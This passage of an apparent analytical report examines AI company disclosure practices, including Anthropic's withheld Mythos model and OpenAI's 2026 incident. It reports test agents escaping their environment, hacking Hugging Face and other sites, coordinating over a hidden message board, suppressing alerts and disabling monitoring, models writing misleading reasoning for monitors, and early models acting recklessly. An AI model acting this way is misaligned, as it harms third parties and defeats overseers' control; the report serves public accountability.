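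Companies also became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### Scoring the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to the eight commitments that companies began signing in July 2023. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the pledges, and wrote criteria for each answer. They counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

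| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models through red teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Secure model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on abilities, limitations and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
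| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, less often than the scorers of the transparency index. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague pledges. It is hard to say, for example, what a company must do to keep a promise of "protecting children".

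The companies' lowest average score was for securing model weights, which a thief would have to copy to steal a model. The study's summary gives this average as 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. Its detailed results give 23%, with ten zeros. The figures differ because of Palantir, a software company that, as far as the researchers knew, does not develop frontier models. The detailed results give it full marks by default, while the summary counts it as zero.

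Anthropic's score on this commitment shows how the method works. The first question was whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment. To get the point, it had to describe protections specific to the weights, because general cybersecurity practices did not count. Anthropic got the point because it had written that it was introducing several such protections, including controls that require two people to act together.

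The second question was whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats that covers its models or AI services. Anthropic's safety framework indicated that it had one, which earned another point. No other company earned this point on the evidence. The third question was whether only staff who need the weights for their work can access them. The framework discussed tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to the weights, so Anthropic did not get the point. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored two out of three, or 67%. Only Palantir, with its default marks, scored higher.

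Anthropic probably lost the third point because of how it worded a document, since a company with an insider-threat programme would be unlikely to let all its staff copy its most valuable files. But the two points it won also depend on its own description of its protections, and the researchers had no way to check whether those protections worked.

### Silence and paperwork

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may be keeping a commitment on which it scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and scored zero on them. Companies also have good reason not to describe their security in detail, since that would help a thief. A zero on security means even less for Meta and IBM, which let anyone download the weights of their main models, so the pledge to protect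 weights matters only for their unreleased models.

Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three questions on weights, so some disclosure must be possible. Wan and colleagues later found that eight of their 13 companies disclosed security measures against the theft of weights, in part because the index had led companies to publish more. This suggests that many of the earlier zeros went to companies that had such measures but hadn't disclosed them, although the two studies covered different companies and some may have improved their security in the meantime.

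The transparency index also gives a company that openly declines to answer the same zero as one that says nothing. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with one stock sentence about protecting proprietary information. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing, for instance, that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help competitors work out its methods. Readers learn more from such answers than from silence.

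High scores can also mislead, because a company can earn points with documents that reveal little about what it does. In the transparency index, a company that lacks a piece of information still gets the point if it says so and names the supplier that has it. In the White House study, eight companies got full marks for identifying AI-generated audio and images because their main models produce neither, which inflates the 92% average. Meta got a point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

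Scores for safety frameworks are even further removed from practice, because they measure promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores how far companies commit to sharing their test results. Anthropic gets 77%, and OpenAI and Microsoft get 64%. Google DeepMind gets 43%, partly because it only "aims" to inform governments of certain dangers. Readers can use these scores to see what to hold a company to, but someone still has to check whether it follows through.

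These scores barely reflect delays in publishing. Google got 86% for public reporting in the White House study, which assessed one main model for each company. Three months after the study's cut-off, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card. In the transparency index, a company loses one point out of 100 for publishing its risk results late, the same as for not revealing how much water it used, so a missing safety report barely affects the total even when it is what the public most needs.

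### Other indices and the choice of questions

The most recent large comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, deciding for themselves which evidence mattered most. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time, did not return the survey.

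| Company | White House pledges, 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Transparency index, 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Information sharing, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | B- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | B+ |
| Google | 77% | 41 | B- |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | D |

OpenAI came first in the White House study and seventh of 13 in the transparency index, while IBM was mediocre in the White House study and far ahead in the index. Most of the difference comes from the choice of questions. Many of the pledges in the White House study concern safety testing and reporting, which OpenAI documents fairly well. A third of the transparency index concerns what goes into a model, and IBM got all 34 of those points while OpenAI got no more than three. The index is more useful to someone worried about copyright or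 energy use, but IBM's score of 95 is a poor guide to which company to trust when the concern is dangerous abilities.

The Future of Life Institute's grades for information sharing also take into account a company's stance on AI regulation and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can be fairly open about a plan that experts consider inadequate. The three leading companies got better grades for sharing information than they did overall, but no company got higher than a D+ for its plans to control future systems that might match or exceed human abilities. The experts also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds.

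The institute says it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling whether a company is bad at safety or just bad at publishing what it does. The survey helps a little, but the companies supply those answers too.

xAI fares much better in another scheme. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, and placed xAI among the leaders, at about 80%. The weighting is only part of the reason, since they examined the documents for Grok 4.1, which had a model card, while the transparency index scored Grok 3. Their scoring was automated and cost less than $3 for 50 models. Automated scoring makes mistakes, as the transparency index's team found with its own agent, but at that price researchers could score a company's documents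 on the day it releases a model and again a month later, which would show what it had published late.

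## Claude Mythos Preview and models kept inside companies

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected companies and non-profits so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's own staff had been using the model for six weeks when the system card was published. Anthropic told the public what it was withholding, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

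### Six weeks of internal use

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before it published the system card. It first held a 24-hour review, which it had not done for any earlier model, because it was worried by what it had seen during training. While only a small group had access, teams checked, among other things, whether the model would try to steal its own weights or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They found no evidence that it was coherently pursuing unwanted goals, and research leaders approved wider use.

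The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff gave the model real work. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, in which the model generally took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. It acknowledged in the card that it had not known how risky these versions were when it deployed them, and that the review had not tested the model enough on long tasks. Only insiders and a few early testers could know during those six weeks that the review had missed something, though six weeks is short compared with the six months for which OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it.

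Many of the Glasswing partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The public learned of it by accident on 26 March, when news broke that Anthropic had left draft blog posts about it in an unsecured database. The company then confirmed to Fortune that it was testing the model and warned of serious cybersecurity risks. Since Anthropic was already drafting posts about the model, it probably planned to announce it anyway, and the leak made the news public 12 days early.

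### What the card disclosed and left out

The 2023 White House pledges cover only public releases, so they did not require Anthropic to publish the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The card was the company's first for a model it was not making generally available.

The longest part of the card, about 90 pages, examines whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends, while about seven pages cover the hacking ability that led the company to withhold it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67%. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed a similar exercise on a simulated industrial system.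 Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic also published some unflattering information, including that it had discovered oversights late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. It also gave a rare estimate of how much an unreleased model helps its developer. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though their answers varied widely. Anthropic thought the effect on its overall research progress was much smaller, less than a doubling, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power.

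The section on training names only broad types of data, and Anthropic also withheld the research advances behind the model's unusually large jump in ability. The company's safety framework has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, so Anthropic had to judge whether earlier models had caused the jump. It concluded from interviews with the people involved that human researchers were responsible. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", although some outside reviewers got more detail.

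A companion document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), has passages blacked out. Anthropic says it removed text that would help people misuse AI or is commercially sensitive, and in some footnotes it attributes a particular cut to intellectual property. This is more informative than OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which gave much the same two reasons for all its omissions at once. Anthropic's technical staff can read the full text, and the company promised to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate.

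Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many flaws that nobody had yet repaired. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a longer text. It reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the text by April. Developers could use the same technique for other information they have good reason to publish late, such as safety results for an unreleased model.

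Anthropic's most important decision about Mythos Preview was to withhold it. The company stated in a footnote to the system card that its safety framework did not require this, so someone who had read only the framework could not have predicted the decision.

### How access widened

The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced that the programme would extend to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

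A week later, 63 days after the April announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a weaker model answers questions put to Fable 5 on certain subjects. So the public gained most of the new abilities but not the full hacking ability, which Anthropic reserved for the defenders using Mythos 5.

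The American government then intervened. In mid-June it barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. The Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders in a letter dated 26 June, as Fortune (2026) reported, and within days Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide (Fortune (2026)).

Since 6 October, security professionals with a paid account have been able to apply for one of three levels of access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. On 30 November, the company gave verified security teams in the American public sector access to a newer model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale.

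### The case for giving defenders a head start

In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without protections against misuse. If so, withholding Mythos from everyone would only postpone the danger, while letting the people who maintain widely used software use it would give them time to prepare.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this argument as a mathematical game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The company moves first and can release a new AI model to both other players at once, keep it from both, or give it to the defender alone for a period and then to everyone. The defender and the attacker then race over the same software flaws, in rounds that each represent a week.

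The attacker has to find a flaw and build a working method of attack, called an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. In each round that the attacker uses an exploit, the damage is proportional to the share of users still unprotected. The attacker can also find a flaw faster by studying a published patch to work out what it repairs.

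The AI model that a player has determines the chance, *p*, of completing a step in any one round, so a step takes 1/*p* rounds on average. For Mythos Preview, the researchers put the chances at 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. For Opus 4.6 the figures are 22%, 14%, 24% and 29%. Shipping a tested patch always takes one round. Adding up the steps gives these average times for a single flaw, leaving out the attacker's shortcut:

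| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the model to both sides makes both faster but doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. The defender finishes first only when the attacker is limited to the older model.

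In the full game, with two flaws, the company does best by giving the defender exclusive access to Mythos Preview for 24 rounds, or about 168 days. This reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. Landolt and colleagues also repeated the calculation for four successive model upgrades, varying their estimates at random within a plausible range. Giving the defender some early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the runs, depending on the upgrade.

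The general result is more trustworthy than the figure of 168 days. With one flaw instead of two, the best period is only about half as long. It also depends on what a delay costs the company, and the researchers had no public data on that. A panel of five simulated security experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated the chances of success from benchmark results and other published evidence.

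Landolt and colleagues also assumed that the attacker stays a full generation behind throughout. A rival's release or a theft would end the head start early. Bloomberg News reported that unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. In the game, the speeds of writing and testing patches affect the attacker's success more than anything else about the AI models. In practice, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. According to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, defenders had fixed less than 1% by September. The game includes at most three flaws at a time, so it probably makes the defender's work look much too easy. That could justify a longer head start, but it also suggests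 that early access will achieve little unless somebody pays for the repairs. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

### Publicity and the choice of partners

When a company calls its product too dangerous to sell, it also advertises how good the product is. The Glasswing announcement promoted Mythos Preview as the best model yet on various coding tests, and listed the price for participants after they used up $100 million in free credits. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) was sceptical, writing that the model was "supposedly" so good that Anthropic had to hold it back.

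Some of the evidence was weaker than the headlines suggested. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model attacked part of the Firefox browser without the browser's main layers of defence in place. Nearly every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. Outside researchers found that eight open models, including a very small one, could identify one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

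Still, people outside Anthropic confirmed that the ability was real. According to Landolt and colleagues, the British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic also gave up sales by withholding the model, though outsiders cannot tell how many. A shortage of computing power, which several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues named as a reason to keep models internal, would have reduced those lost sales. Anthropic benefited from the publicity whatever its motive, so that benefit is weak evidence that its stated reason was false.

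The objection about favouritism is harder to dismiss. Anthropic chose who could protect themselves first, and its first group included some of the richest companies in the world. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sold access to the model through their cloud services. Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water, healthcare and communications had been poorly represented. Starting with large software makers makes sense because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who uses it. But a hospital or a small bank also runs its own software, which no one else will repair. *The Oracle's Gambit* doesn't address this objection because it treats all defenders as a single player.

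### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

The public knows far more about Mythos Preview than about most models that companies keep to themselves. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

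According to these sources, some models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problem can be solved, some would keep future models for internal use only, and others want the companies to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

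OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company denied that it has such models or that its staff are worried about them.

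Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and some of what they described is public knowledge. For example, an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Anthropic certainly has models well ahead of its products. The claims about safety are much harder to check. Readers do not know how many of the sources work at each company, how many have used the models themselves, or whether any have a grievance or a favoured policy. The article also does not identify the models that caused the worry or give results and dates for the tests. It is good evidence of a serious dispute, but it is not enough to determine which side is right.

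Keeping the strongest models internal would also weaken disclosure norms, because a model that a company never releases may never get a system card, even if it writes much of the company's code and helps train its successors.

### What companies could report about internal use

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a way to fill this gap. They focus on models that do "privileged tasks" inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems the company uses to develop its models. A model counts even if customers can also use it, because the risk comes from its access to sensitive work. The proposal covers four kinds of information.

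| Category | Examples | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the models differ from public ones; their share of the computing power spent on running models internally | Early warning of dangerous abilities and of faster AI research | Reveals strategy to rivals and may intensify racing |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction | Indicates how much harm a failure could cause | Reveals trade secrets and may attract criticism |
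| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to fool its own monitors | Lets outside experts judge the safeguards and find weaknesses | Could help attackers, or a misaligned model, to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report incidents | Shows who controls the models and whether anyone checks | May embarrass the company and discourage it from examining itself closely |

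To limit these risks, Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators in confidence. This deals fairly well with the risks from attackers and rivals. They acknowledge that it does less to prevent embarrassment, because a regulator may also dislike what it reads. There is also a danger that a company will avoid looking for problems it would have to report, which is especially troubling because the public would see only a reassuring report.

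For companies unwilling to answer every question, they suggest starting with four:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards are in place
- what proportion of changes to the system for training frontier models a human expert reviews, and how

The last would be particularly useful because it is a number that outsiders could track from one report to the next as companies hand more of the work to AI.

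Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. A company could base the public version on the confidential summaries that California already requires. The Mythos Preview card appeared 42 days after staff began using the model, well within the 90 days. But Anthropic considered the model a large enough advance to create a new safety review for it, so starting to use it surely counts as a significant change. Under this proposal, Anthropic would have had to publish at least a short report in late February, a month before the leak.

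Outsiders would still have trouble telling whether such reports were true. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later show that they had. This argument is persuasive only if somebody can compare the record with what happened inside the company. Charnock and colleagues point to an early example of outside access, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models for a joint report on the risks.

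## How OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents became public

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, often with little supervision. These agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the White House pledge to report on public releases did not cover it.

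Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. Reports of incidents at other organisations followed in September, and critics concluded that OpenAI discloses such incidents only after someone else has found them. Koch (2026) makes this case with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. The three are not neutral, since between them they have worked at a leading AI company and helped whistleblowers speak out, but readers can check much of their argument against the dates.

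### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The account of the first announcement comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission | One OpenAI team |
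| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's on-call staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at first |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detects the break-in | Hugging Face |
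| 16 July | Hugging Face makes its first public statement | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to check on its own data | Nobody new |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its first public statement | The public |
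| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR publishes its own report | The public |

OpenAI told the public quickly once it knew that its agents were responsible. Its first statement came one day after it made that connection, two days after its own alert and ten days after the break-in began. Hugging Face was also quick. On Thursday 16 July, before it had worked out whether the intruders had reached customer data, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

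The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* called the timeline striking because OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models had carried out the attack. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The article relied on what OpenAI had published by late July. The August report showed that the first signs went back to May.

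The parties also disagree about who noticed the problem. In its first statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to California's attorney general, who later sued the company, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

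OpenAI's August report does not fully support either version. There was an alert on 19 July, but it concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, which OpenAI treats as separate from the events that led to the break-in. The security team at first saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI therefore detected the activity in its own network, but not the break-in that its July statement appeared to describe.

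Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, and would probably have soon worked out whose agents they were even if OpenAI had said nothing. OpenAI's prompt admission is therefore weaker evidence of openness than the one-day lag suggests, though a company determined to hide the incident would have been unlikely to call Hugging Face.

### The warnings before July

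OpenAI had at least three chances to learn that its test environment was not containing the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test, noticed that the agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, reported the flaw to the software's outside developer, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

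In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post accompanying the technical report, OpenAI said that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders" who handled the 5 July incident. It conceded that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since information often fails to pass between teams in a fast-growing company. It is less convincing because, by OpenAI's own account, both the May team and the June responders had seen the messages, and the June responders were handling the same kind of security alert as their colleagues a week later.

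None of these earlier events became public until August, more than two months after the May observations. It is hard to argue that OpenAI should have announced each of them, because software companies deal with internal security problems all the time and a public notice about every one would be useless. But a test environment that fails to contain an AI model trained to find security flaws is a danger to other people, and in May the agents had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, including to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack. A private warning to Hugging Face could still have been useful, if anyone at OpenAI knew about the activity at the time.

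OpenAI may not have known, because it did not run its automated monitors on the hacking tests. These monitors read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the company was already using them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident accomplishes little if the company isn't monitoring for incidents.

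### From the first statement to the August reports

The headline of OpenAI's July statement presented the two companies as partners responding to a "security incident". OpenAI said openly in the text, but not in the headline, that its models were the attackers. It named one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, acknowledged that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and called the event unprecedented. It also invited security teams to apply for access to its models to improve their own defences.

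Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the next day that some observers praised the frankness and others were unimpressed. "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," wrote David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He had a point about the tone, but the statement also gave defenders a usable warning five weeks before the full report was ready. A purely legalistic notice might have told them much less.

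The bigger complaint was about missing detail. On 23 July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, saying the investigation was still going on. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the company promised the next day to release a technical report after finishing its review, but gave no date. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had welcomed OpenAI's collaboration in the first announcement, but by 25 July he was asking for "radical transparency", including releasing details of the attack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

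A group of state attorneys general also demanded information from OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they wanted the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe, and to protect employees who reported harmful conduct from retaliation.

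OpenAI released further details in stages. On 28 July it clarified that the more capable of the two models, which it had called "pre-release" a week earlier, was a research prototype that it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. On 5 August it described the agents' message board at Black Hat, a security conference. It published the full 37-page technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement, which is a respectable time for a forensic investigation of this size.

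On the same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a 91-page report by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The report drew on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and roughly 700 had taken part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with the earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. Outsiders who discussed the incident had greatly underestimated its size for five weeks.

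The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Their report is good independent evidence about the agents, but it is much less useful for judging OpenAI's conduct because of what it left out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. Greenblatt (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the report, also attributed those dates to the company. Redwood's website gives a wider range, starting on 26 June.

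With either range, the investigation stopped six days before OpenAI's alert and eight days before its announcement. Wijk and colleagues listed the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation as outside their scope. They therefore could not establish who at OpenAI had seen the warnings in May, or whether anyone suspected the company's agents when Hugging Face described a swarm of agents on 16 July. The public still depends on OpenAI's account for those answers. Outside investigators could answer these questions by interviewing staff and reading internal messages, although OpenAI later dismissed a researcher who had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators.

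Hugging Face can confirm when OpenAI contacted it, and the developer of the software that the agents exploited can confirm when it heard about the first flaw. Those dates are therefore harder to misreport, accidentally or deliberately, than dates that exist only in OpenAI's records.

### Incidents at other organisations

OpenAI's record on the other incidents is worse. In its 28 July update, the company mentioned "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services. Four of the accounts were connected with Hugging Face, and "a few" others were from other tests. OpenAI did not name the services but promised to notify their owners directly. It had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

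In September, journalists reported that agents had also got into a German-language wiki, websites of American government agencies, and a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Koch links to the press reports mentioned here.

| Organisation | First report or earliest report Koch cites | Who disclosed it first | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own statement, 16 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI spoke 10 days after the attack began |
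| German-language wiki | Reuters, 4 September | Outside investigators | Weeks, according to Koch |
| Australian Medicare site | New York Times, 23 September | Unclear | Unclear |
| US government websites | New York Times, 25 September | Unclear | Unclear |

Koch does not give the dates of the incidents, which are needed to calculate the last two lags. The order of events in those cases is also uncertain. A newspaper may have found an incident independently or heard about it from an organisation that OpenAI had already warned, and these possibilities would reflect very differently on OpenAI.

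The German case fits the critics' account best. Reuters reported it as a previously undisclosed breakout nine days after OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face. According to Koch, OpenAI had by then kept the incident quiet for weeks. If that is right, the company knew about it, or was about to learn of it, while finishing a long public report on a similar attack, and either chose to leave it out or had not yet decided what to do. A report on one incident does not have to cover every other, but readers in late August could easily have thought that the Hugging Face report and the July update together covered all the important cases.

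Critics are right that OpenAI spoke about the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face did, but the reason they give is misleading. The evidence suggests that OpenAI had not known about the break-in earlier, and nobody outside had yet publicly blamed the company.

OpenAI sometimes disclosed incidents without outsiders forcing it to. In August it described the misbehaviour in May and the agents' takeover of parts of its own network, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. In early October it volunteered the embarrassing fact that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These disclosures were mostly about OpenAI's own systems. When agents entered other people's systems, OpenAI tended to tell the owners privately and give the public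 a vague total.

There is a good argument for telling the owners first, since a victim may need time to repair its systems and may not want publicity at all. That justifies withholding names and technical details, though less so with each week that passes after the repairs. It does not justify withholding a running count of the organisations OpenAI had warned, with the date of each incident and no names. Such a count would have shown outsiders in August whether there were far more cases than "a small number". If the review had found only a few by then, the count would now be OpenAI's best defence.

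Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accepted part of the criticism. "We have not been as fast as we would have liked," he said of the delays, as quoted by Koch. He acknowledged slowness but not concealment, and his remark does not make clear whether the company was slow to find the incidents, understand them or talk about them. Koch also cites a complaint from Congress that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members who had asked about other incidents, and slowness would not explain such a refusal.

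Anthropic has disclosed much of its models' misbehaviour in system cards, including the reckless behaviour of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, apparently without being prompted by press reports. But the press was first to report the company's own security lapses over Mythos.

System cards are a reasonable place to report minor incidents, since readers can consider them alongside the model's test results. They are a bad way to report an attack on somebody else, because a developer publishes a card when a model is ready, which may be weeks after the incident, and may never publish one for an internal research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's separate announcement, a day after it identified the cause, was a better way to report such an attack.

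### California's investigation and lawsuit

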